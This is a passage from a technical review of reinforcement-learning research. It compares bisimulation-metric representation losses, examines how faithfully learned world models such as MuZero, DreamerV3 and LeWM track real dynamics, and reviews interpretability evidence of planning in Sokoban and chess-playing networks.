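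Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the policy-dependent distance can be zero between states where the agent should act differently, such as rooms s1 and s3. Their loss compares state-action pairs, so Left in s1 has a distance of 0 from Left in s2 and 1 from Left in s3. Their method also learns how to weight the reward gap against the gap between next states. However, the distance between whole states still averages over independently chosen actions, so, as with MICo, a state can have a nonzero distance from itself when the policy is random.

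They added the old and new losses to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly altered images, and compared them on nine control tasks. The original MICo and SimSR each scored below plain DrQ-v2 in seven of the nine. The revised MICo beat plain DrQ-v2 in eight tasks, and the revised SimSR beat it in all nine. In a task where an arm must reach a small target, plain DrQ-v2 scored 572, SimSR 95 and the revised SimSR 857. The metric methods had only three training runs per task. The results give good evidence of how much a badly specified metric can hurt performance, but they don't show how the methods handle distractors, because the backgrounds were plain.

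Roh and colleagues keep the target unchanged but make the distance between representations adjustable. A fixed formula weights every direction in the representation equally, which may be too rigid to fit the target. A network that can output any number for any pair is too flexible, because it can learn the targets by itself while the encoder barely changes. They therefore compute the distance from the difference between the two representations, using a small network to set the weight of each direction for that pair. They report that this substantially improves several existing methods on image-based control.

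It also allows two states to be close under the adjusted distance while their representations remain far apart. The earlier example encoder stored colour as 0 or 10 and the rewarded side as +1 or −1. Giving colour a tiny weight makes s1 and s2 close under the adjusted distance, but the later layers still receive representations that are 10 apart.

### Five methods and two baselines

Most of these papers judged their methods by reward and combined the metric loss with several other losses and architectural changes, so a higher score could come from any of them. To separate these causes, Luo and colleagues compared DBC, DBC with the length limit, MICo, SimSR and RAP against plain SAC and SAC with DeepMDP's losses added. They used 20 tasks in which the agent receives the machine's joint positions and speeds plus random numbers, and 14 in which it sees images. Varying the kind and amount of noise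 gave 370 configurations. They trained each method 12 times in each configuration with joint readings and five times in each with images.

They also measured the representations themselves, with a quantity they call the denoising factor:

denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the representations of two observations of the same underlying state with different noise. N is the average distance between the representations of two observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. The factor is 1 if noise doesn't affect the representation, and 0 if the representations of observations that differ only in noise are as far apart, on average, as those of random observations.

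The two-number code for the rooms is a small example. There are four equally common rooms, each red or blue with the reward on the left or the right, and colour counts as the noise.

| How the encoder stores colour | P | N | Denoising factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 5 | 5.55 | 0.05 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Like representational similarity analysis, the factor detects differences in organisation that a probe would miss.

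In the tasks without images, SimSR had the highest rewards and denoising factors in most cases. RAP did best in most image tasks. DBC consistently came last, and the two baselines without any metric loss did well in both groups. RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning, because Luo and colleagues kept its published settings, which set the weight β on the angle to one millionth. They say this almost disables metric learning. RAP also used different learning rates and representations twice as long as most of the others.

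SimSR's advantage largely disappeared when Luo and colleagues gave all the methods layer normalisation, which is similar to SimSR's own step of scaling every representation to length 1. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the representation's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. They tested it on six tasks ranging from easy to hard, with strong noise. The table shows each method's average score over those tasks, where 1,000 is the maximum.

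| Method | Metric loss | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with length limit | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP more than doubled its score and matched SimSR. On the hardest finger-turning task, its score rose from 168 to 926. SimSR performed much worse without its self-prediction loss. The two best methods therefore both used self-prediction and controlled the scale of their representations, but only SimSR trained distances.

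The study also casts doubt on the test that made DBC well known. Papers on metric learning usually play greyscale videos behind the robot, even when their illustrations show colour. For SAC and DeepMDP, these videos were hardly more difficult than a clean background, although the background fills more than 90% of the image. SAC lost little reward even when the videos at test time were new. Switching to new videos was much harder when they were in colour, and random noise in every background pixel was the most difficult setting. A good score with greyscale video is therefore weak evidence that an agent's encoder has learned anything special about consequences.

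Luo and colleagues isolated the effect of the metric loss by training a separate encoder on a SAC agent's experience, without letting the encoder influence the agent's behaviour. They kept the two separate because the denoising factor depends on which states an agent visits, so scores from agents with different policies are not strictly comparable. Encoders trained only with a metric loss filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only with self-prediction. Layer normalisation widened the gap because it helped self-prediction a lot and the metric losses only a little. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. MICo's denoising factor stayed low, as expected of a distance that keeps bisimilar states apart.

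This comparison favoured self-prediction in one respect. The six tasks added random numbers that changed completely at every step, and self-prediction drops this kind of noise most easily. The result could well be different for a distractor that stays the same for a whole episode, such as the colour of the walls. An accurate bisimulation metric would still remove that kind of distractor.

### The metric or its approximations?

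Defenders of metric learning can reply that none of the five methods trained on the exact bisimulation metric. Luo and colleagues themselves prove that this metric removes distractors completely if the noise evolves on its own and affects neither the rewards nor the rest of the state. The calculation starts with all distances at zero. Two observations of the same underlying state with different backgrounds have equal rewards for any action, and their next states can be matched so that each pair again differs only in background. These pairs are at distance zero, so matching them adds nothing to the distance between the original observations. That distance is therefore still zero after one round of the calculation and, by the same argument, after every later round.

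The policy-dependent metric has this property only if the policy ignores the noise, which an optimal policy need not do. Suppose one door gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and another leads to a reward of 1 a step later. With γ = 0.9, both are worth 0.9, so an optimal agent may take the first door in front of one background and the second in front of another. The two observations show the same state, but the agent's rewards differ at each step, and the policy-dependent distance between the observations is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. A method that matched this distance perfectly would keep information about the background.

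The practical versions add further errors. They use rewards collected by earlier policies, but the metric they aim at is defined for the current policy. Their transition models are imperfect, and the other losses train the encoder towards different goals. Luo and colleagues also left out the intrinsic rewards and action prediction that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong had proposed, and for most methods used settings that earlier researchers had tuned on images. Their study is strong evidence against the claim that these losses, as people use them, are what makes agents robust to distractors, but much weaker evidence against organising a representation by bisimulation.

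But this defence is limited because the exact metric can't feasibly be computed for any task with images. Even on the small grid where Albers and colleagues could compute it, training distances to match it did not always improve the agent's choices.

The successes also don't establish that an encoder distinguishes states by their futures in the way bisimulation requires. Better scores can come from normalisation or self-prediction, and even a perfect denoising factor of 1 shows only that the encoder has removed the noise. An encoder that kept only each state's value would also reach 1, although it would merge s1 with s3, and a state that gives a reward now with one that leads to a slightly larger reward later.

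## Do learned world models follow the real dynamics?

DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control predict the next representation only to improve the encoder. Other agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows each action, and use it either to compare actions before choosing one or to practise on simulated experience. A world model learns only what reduces its training loss, and researchers use quite different losses. Even an agent that relies heavily on its world model may therefore not represent states by what really follows from them.

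### Predicting pictures, rewards or representations

DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its observations. Its internal state combines a memory, which a recurrent network updates at every step, with random variables that describe the current moment. During training, the model infers these variables from the current observation. When it simulates future steps, it has no observations, so it predicts the variables from the memory. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The actor and critic learn from the simulated sequences.

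The loss also penalizes differences between the inferred and predicted variables. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes this as a balance between preserving sensory information and making the representation predictable. The redrawing part of the loss weights information roughly by the number of pixels it affects, so in the five rooms DreamerV3 would have to record the colour of the walls. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) notes that this can make an agent focus on visually rich details irrelevant to the task, and presents a variant that predicts compact internal representations instead.

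MuZero, which plays Atari games, Go and chess, never redraws anything. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its training:

1. An encoder turns the current state into a representation.
2. A dynamics network takes this representation and the action that the agent really took, and outputs the next representation and a predicted reward. It repeats this for several steps, using only its own output and the recorded actions.
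3. At each step, another network predicts the value and the probability of each action.
4. The loss compares these predictions with the real rewards, with an estimate of the return, and with how often the agent's search tried each action.

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible action sequences inside the model, concentrating on the promising ones. The loss does not require a predicted representation to match the encoder's output for the real next state. MuZero could therefore represent room s1 and its blue twin s2 identically, but not s1 and s3, because the same action earns a different reward in s3.

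This kind of training is closely related to bisimulation. In a task without randomness, two states are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions earns the same rewards from both. A model that predicted the rewards correctly for every sequence would therefore have to represent all non-bisimilar states differently. But MuZero trains only on sequences the agent has played.

TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control tasks such as moving robot joints, also predicts rewards and values, and it adds a self-prediction loss. It therefore combines both of DeepMDP's losses with value prediction.

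*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a world model that learns from recorded observations and actions without using rewards or reconstructing images. Its main loss is the squared error in predicting the next representation. A second term prevents collapse by projecting the representations onto 1,024 random directions and pushing each projection towards a normal distribution. To plan, LeWM encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final representation is close to the goal's representation.

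LeWM is trained without rewards, so its training does not distinguish distractors from things that matter. It favours whatever is predictable and varies enough to spread the representations out. LeWM was not trained to redraw the scene, but a separately trained decoder could recover it from the model's 192 numbers. In Yu and colleagues' object-counting experiment, where training included reward prediction, the decoder could not recover such details.

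Maes and colleagues also measured how much LeWM's prediction error rose after an impossible event. It rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but the rise was smaller and not significant when an object changed colour. LeWM may represent physical change more strongly than appearance, or colours may have varied so little in the training data that the encoder did not need to represent them.

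### Wrong about the world, right about value

A model can be inaccurate and still be good enough for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, developed a theory of which errors are harmless. An earlier version of the theory starts from the Bellman update for a policy π, which turns any function v of the state into a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = average over π's actions of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of v over the next states) ]

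A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if the Bellman update gives the same result in both. Adding policies and functions makes the condition stricter. If the set includes all of them, only a perfect model qualifies.

Proper value equivalence drops the arbitrary functions and requires only that every policy in the set has the same value in the model as in reality, from every state. Many wrong models meet this requirement. Suppose a model predicts that corridor c1 leads to the blue room s2, when it really leads to the red room s1. The model is properly value equivalent for all policies that act the same way in both rooms. More generally, Grimm and colleagues proved that if some feature, such as the background of an image, never affects the values of the policies in the set, a model can predict anything about how that feature changes and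 still be properly value equivalent.

They also proved that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is optimal in reality. Leaving out even one policy can break the guarantee, because that policy may be the only optimal one. For example, suppose a model predicts that c1 gives an immediate reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. The model is value equivalent for a policy that goes left in s1, because 0.9 is the right value for an agent that earns a reward of 1 one step later. But an agent that goes right in s1 earns nothing, and the model still predicts 0.9.

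According to Grimm and colleagues, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on its error under proper value equivalence, given mild assumptions. But the training data come from MuZero's own play, so the practical question is how accurate the model is outside that play.

### MuZero away from familiar play

He et al. trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic. They compared the discounted rewards that a given sequence of actions earned with those the model predicted.

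For MuZero's own policy, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. MuZero had trained on these same lengths, so even within them its model was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had produced its data.

They then tested all possible action sequences of eight steps in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger its model's error. Models from early in training also gave poor estimates of the value of the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This problem was smaller in Breakout, perhaps because policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. If an agent's model underestimates the value of a better policy, the agent is unlikely to discover that policy by planning.

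Cart Pole illustrates one possible reason for these errors. An agent usually receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so a model trained mostly on good play can be right on almost every step by always predicting 1. It will then be wrong about the actions that drop the pole.

To test how much the learned model helped with planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The policy network normally guides which actions the search explores. Without this guidance, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it worked to some extent but much less well than the same search with the real simulator. With the guidance, planning in the learned model improved on the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the guidance kept the search close to familiar actions,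 where the model's errors were smaller.

MuZero always plans with these aids, so the test is weak evidence of how well it plays, but it does show that the model is not a reliable simulator by itself. If MuZero's representation tracks consequences, it mainly tracks those of MuZero's usual behaviour, which is closer to policy-dependent bisimulation than to the original kind. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mostly by giving MuZero a more powerful way to represent values and policies.

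### Finding the ball is not predicting its path

IRIS and DIAMOND, the two networks in Zhang's probing experiments, predict pictures. IRIS uses a tokenizer to compress each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then predicts the tokens of the next frame. DIAMOND generates the next frame by starting with random noise and removing it in stages.

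Probes recovered much of the game's state from both networks, but the controls account for a large part of this success. In Breakout, a linear probe on raw pixels recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly (R² above 0.998), which left the networks almost no room to improve. For the ball's horizontal position, IRIS's tokenizer alone reached 0.83, and the best transformer layer raised this only to 0.85. Both networks did considerably worse on the ball's vertical position, at 0.58 for IRIS and 0.57 for DIAMOND.

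The tokenizer processes one frame at a time, so its output cannot show which way the ball is moving. The IRIS result therefore mostly reflects how well the model compresses an image, not how well it predicts the future. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles positions while the transformer handles change over time, and acknowledges that probes on single frames cannot fully evaluate this. Probing for the ball's velocity or next position would be a better test, but the labels covered only positions and scores.

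The raw-pixel control for the ball may also be too weak. Its strongly negative R² suggests overfitting, since each colour picture has 12,288 numbers but each probe trained on only about 8,000 frames. A probe less prone to overfitting might get more information about the ball from the pixels and narrow the networks' lead.

Zhang's causal evidence is no stronger. Zhang shifted activations along probe directions but did not compare the results with shifts along random directions or check whether the predicted ball moved. Zhang also replaced each of IRIS's 16 tokens in turn. In Breakout, the token for the region with the score and bricks mattered most, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. A token's importance correlated only moderately with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56) and weakly in Pong (0.13).

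*Reading the Room* (2026) includes the kind of control that was missing, testing edits along a probe's direction in a small DreamerV3 against an empirical null. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for dynamics in *RolloutFaith*, where they also measured whether an edit makes later predictions more accurate. They used DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, another transformer-based world model, on three tasks each. They let each model predict a few steps by itself, changed its activations once, and compared its next eight predictions with what really happened.

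Copying in the activations that the real observation would have produced improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, though the gain faded over time in five. For STORM in the platform game CoinRun, the accuracy of the predicted terrain rose from 72% to 96% at the moment of the edit. Eight steps later it was 70%, compared with 61% without the edit.

Edits based on probe directions had much less effect than copying the real activations. One kind raised DIAMOND's later accuracy by 2.3 percentage points in CoinRun but lowered it by 1.1 in the survival game Crafter, where copying raised it by 10.8. The models' activations therefore influence the predicted future, but knowing a probe's direction is rarely enough to correct the prediction. The corrections persisted through the newest generated frame in DIAMOND, through the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and through both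 in STORM.

### What a faithful model would do

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a demanding standard. Let f be the real dynamics, f̂ the learned dynamics, and r the function that takes each real state to its representation. A world model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action, so predicting from the representation gives the same result as taking the real step and then encoding the new state;
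- r is injective, meaning that no two different states have the same representation.

They test the first condition with latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model encodes the start of an episode and then predicts many steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. LRC is the R² between the predicted representation and the one the encoder computes from the real observations. A faithful model scores 100% however far ahead it predicts. Because a collapsed representation is also easy to predict, they test the second condition by training probes to recover the physical state.

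An experiment with artificial errors shows why probes are not enough to test a world model's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with the real simulator of CartPole, a task in which the agent must swing a pole upright by moving a cart. They added noise to the simulator's predictions but not to the state it started from. The reward and LRC both fell, but probes still recovered the current state perfectly because the noise had not affected it.

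They then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on CartPole, Pendulum and Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. A handful of numbers fully describes each task's state. Some versions of each model received these numbers, and others received pictures. The table shows CartPole results for models that received either the full state, or a single picture plus the true velocities. The velocity error is a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

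| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 2.3% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | picture and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWM | state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWM | picture and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward whether its 30-step predictions were good or nearly worthless, while LeWM could fail the task even when its 30-step predictions were good. Thirty steps cover only 0.6 seconds of simulated time, which is too short to plan the whole swing. TD-MPC2 plans only a few steps ahead, but its learned value estimate can identify promising positions without simulating the rest of the swing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3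 may compensate for poorly learned dynamics in this way. LeWM has no policy or value network, so its planner depends entirely on the model.

With pictures alone, the 10-step scores were 64% for DreamerV3, 30% for TD-MPC2 and 97% for LeWM. The test episodes came from a random policy, as did half of LeWM's training data. This may make the ranking unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learned from their own increasingly skilled play. Given the MuZero results, one would expect them to do worse on unfamiliar actions. But this can't fully explain their lower scores, because both scored above 95% on the same kind of test when they received the state directly.

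Much of the difficulty with pictures comes from having to infer velocity from several frames. Across tasks, probes usually recovered positions with errors of 0–7%, but velocities with errors of 3–22%. In CartPole, supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's 10-step score from 30% to 81% with three frames of input. The same change lowered DreamerV3's score from 64% to 38%, possibly because it had the velocities when it encoded observations but not when it predicted future states.

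Maes and colleagues found a similar contrast in LeWM on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the position of the arm's tip but only 0.10 with the speeds of its joints. In a simpler navigation task, LeWM encoded the agent's position about as well as a rival model but planned less successfully. Maes and colleagues conclude that the dynamics model or the planner probably caused this, rather than missing information.

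A world model can fail to learn good dynamics even when its observations contain complete information about the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's state through a scrambling function that can be exactly undone. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three. The encoder could in principle have learned to reverse the scrambling, but training did not produce a good enough solution.

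The paper's abstract concludes that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This fits the agents that learned from images, but it is too strong for the version of LeWM with direct access to the state, which solved CartPole with a 30-step LRC of 99.9% and very small decoding errors. The paper's discussion more carefully describes the results as controlled counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model.

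### Faithfulness and bisimulation disagree

A faithful model keeps the entire state, including parts that never affect reward, whereas bisimulation merges states that differ only in those parts. A representation can therefore match the real dynamics without grouping states as bisimulation does, or the reverse.

DeepMDP merged matching positions on the four identical ring-shaped tracks, as bisimulation requires, but its representation was unfaithful because it no longer showed which track the agent was on. An encoder that copies each observation keeps bisimilar states apart, but it would still be faithful if its model predicted perfectly.

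Neither standard is always better. If the reward later depends on the track, an agent with a faithful model can still learn the new task, while one with the merged representation has lost the information it needs. Similarly, a faithful world model would distinguish the broken vase from the whole one, even though the household robot's reward ignored the vase. But learning a faithful model takes a lot of computation in a visually rich environment, where most of what it must predict is irrelevant to the task.

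When a world model fails to encode a variable, it therefore matters whether that variable affects reward. The velocities in CartPole do. Two states that look the same but have different pole velocities soon lead to different angles and rewards, so they are not bisimilar, and a model that confuses them falls short by both standards.

A low LRC is harder to interpret. The score gives more weight to the parts of the representation that vary most, so a model of a video game could score badly because it mispredicts a changing background, even if it predicts everything relevant to reward. CartPole has no such background, and five numbers determine the whole image.

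### Strong players with weak models

Training a new agent inside a learned model partly avoids this ambiguity, because it tests whether the model is accurate in the ways that matter for playing. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, using five agents that had learned from both real play and imagined experience. They froze each agent's final world model, trained a new policy entirely inside it, and let that policy play the real game. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

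| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

When a separately trained player controlled the paddle, the models' errors were easy to see. In one generated sequence the ball vanished, in another it reversed direction for no reason, and in others the paddle disappeared or did not respond properly to actions. The original agents' policies produced consistent-looking sequences in the same models. This fits the MuZero results, in which the model was most accurate for the agent's usual behaviour. Zhang's probes could read the ball's position from DIAMOND in Pong with an R² of 0.98, yet a policy that learned inside a DIAMOND model of Pong lost badly in the real game.

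The gap also appeared in games other than Pong. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies scored lower than the original agents in 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this comparison because of the computation it requires. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is too consistent across games to be chance.

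Model errors may not explain the whole drop, though. The policies trained in STORM's models scored zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,780 points. A policy that does worse than random has probably learned to exploit a flaw in the model or settled on one useless action. A fairly small error can have that effect, because training selects for behaviour that the model overrates.

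Lu and colleagues suspected that the models neglected the ball because it covers so few pixels, as Anand and colleagues had suggested for other encoders. They trained new models on the same recorded games, giving extra weight to errors in the ball's region. For four of the five models, policies trained on the new versions' pictures scored 6 to 12 points higher but still lost on average. The fifth, STORM, did not improve, perhaps because its main fault was getting the effects of actions wrong.

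Lu and colleagues propose that such models can support strong agents because new real experience keeps correcting them, so they need to be accurate only near the agent's current behaviour. They tested this by freezing models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND then did worse, and TWISTER declined less. Simulus did not decline, and STORM showed no steady trend, so constant correction is only part of the explanation.

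An agent's decisions may also depend on only a small part of its network. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) used an automated method to find subnetworks that store and act on memories. Some kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original weights. If so few weights are enough to play well, errors elsewhere in the model might do little harm.

However, choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training. Applying the same selection to undertrained agents improved them, so the method may partly create good subnetworks instead of only revealing those the full agent relies on. Sobotka's editing experiments are more direct evidence that the agent uses these circuits, because changing them altered its behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

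## Do agents without a world model represent the future?

DQN and PPO agents are called model-free because they have no component that predicts the next state. But the best action now often depends on what the agent will do several moves later, so a network might compute those later moves even though the loss doesn't require it.

The puzzle game Sokoban is a good test. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

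### Reading a plan off the board

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a model-free agent that plays Sokoban with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), carries activations over from one move to the next. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, and each pass through all three is called a tick. Every layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board.

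The researchers guessed that the network plans square by square, and gave each square two labels:

- agent approach direction, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never";
- box push direction, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended. They then trained a linear probe to predict a square's label from the 32 activations at that square. The probe had just 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible labels. Because most squares are labelled "never", the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five labels equally, however rare they are.

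Probes on the network's activations did far better than control probes on the raw observation. A control probe that reads one square is a weak baseline, because its input shows only what stands on that square. Reading the surrounding 3-by-3 patch improved the control considerably, but it remained far behind. The larger patch hardly improved the probes on the activations, so the network seems to store information about a square's future at that square.

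When drawn as arrows, the decoded labels usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the published examples, several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked short route with a longer one. To measure how the plans developed, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks. Because the labels record what the agent later did, the rise shows that the activations gradually came to encode the agent's eventual route, but it doesn't show that the route improved. However, among snapshots of the network from early training, those with more decodable plans also had a larger increase in levels solved when given extra thinking time.

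To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They shifted the activations on the short route along the probe's "never" direction, and shifted the activations at the start of the long route towards taking that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for shifts of similar size in random directions in brackets.

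| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| A box's path | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, but the probe's directions did much better in every case. This is strong evidence that the decoded plans influence what the agent does. It is less clear how common such plans are. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pacman. They leave open whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

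### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of another DRC with three layers and three ticks. They found that reading the network's planned moves doesn't require a probe. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, and many channels stand for a direction. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box that reaches that square to the right. Some channels hold moves for the next ten steps or so and others hold later moves, so the network can store two routes that cross the same square at different times.

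The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network builds a route as follows:

1. Weights that read the picture activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
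2. Small patterns of weights, called plan extension kernels, spread this activation to the neighbouring square in the channel's direction. Some extend routes forward from a box and others backward from a target. Weaker kernels turn corners.
3. Obstacles produce negative activation. The kernels carry it back along the route and so erase dead ends.
4. Where short-term channels for different directions compete at one square, they suppress each other until the strongest is left.

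Two experiments support this account. When the researchers removed the weights between two competing channels, both routes stayed active. When they made the extension kernels 1.4 times stronger, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level.

The kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode which square a move leads to. The network learned this without having to predict its next observation.

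Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the agent's next action more reliably by editing channels than by using probe directions. For channels that track the agent's own movement, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe directions. They argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from a much larger network, the one used by Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the paper tests the network alone, which picks a move in one pass. The network had learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, so its training data reflected look-ahead, although it can't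 run that search itself.

The study used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the chessboard. The "third move" is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands with those from a slightly altered position reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

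They also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Blocking that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so these results don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though a probe for that move was not very accurate. When a position had two good lines of play, disturbing the squares of one line often made the network choose the other. The effects varied greatly with the type of position. The connection Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most when the opponent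 captured on the square the player had just moved to.

An agent may represent the future correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would produce. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Future moves could still be decoded in these puzzles, with up to 79% accuracy compared with 90% in solved ones, and blocking the same connection still made the right move less likely. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the one it chose.

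The last layers tended to favour safe moves over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 to counteract this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. In a broader set, the same shift also let Leela solve 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Some of the gain may therefore come from bolder play, which suits puzzles, rather than from uncovering answers the network had already computed.

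### A plan is not a grouping of states

Encoding future actions is different from representing states by their consequences. Corridor c1 leads to a room where Left earns 1, and corridor c4 leads to a room where Left earns 0.5. An agent that goes left everywhere has the same plan in both corridors, "Left, Left". An encoder that stored only the plan would represent both corridors identically, although c1 leads to twice the reward.

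Conversely, an agent can plan differently in bisimilar states, as with the two equally valuable doors and the changing background. Being able to decode an agent's plan is therefore not evidence that it represents states with equivalent futures similarly.

A list of future actions is closest to action similarity, extended over several steps. The Sokoban network stores more than that, because its box channels describe what will happen to the boxes, but only for the moves the agent intends to make. Policy-dependent bisimulation similarly ignores actions that the policy never takes. The channels also leave out part of the reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations along a route don't reflect its length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner.

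These experiments looked for planned moves and did not compare how the network represents whole positions. Two kinds of Sokoban board pairs could be used to test this. Boards that differ only in a sealed-off area are bisimilar. The other kind of pair would differ by one wall that makes only one of the boards solvable, though they look almost the same. If the network organised boards by consequences, its activations should be more similar for the first kind of pair than for the second.

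### What a general agent has to know

The Sokoban agent and Leela each have a single, fixed goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many goals. Their theorem has three main premises:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
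- The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action.
- For every goal made of up to n successive subgoals, including goals that offer a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

If these hold, the agent's choices are enough to estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

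√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

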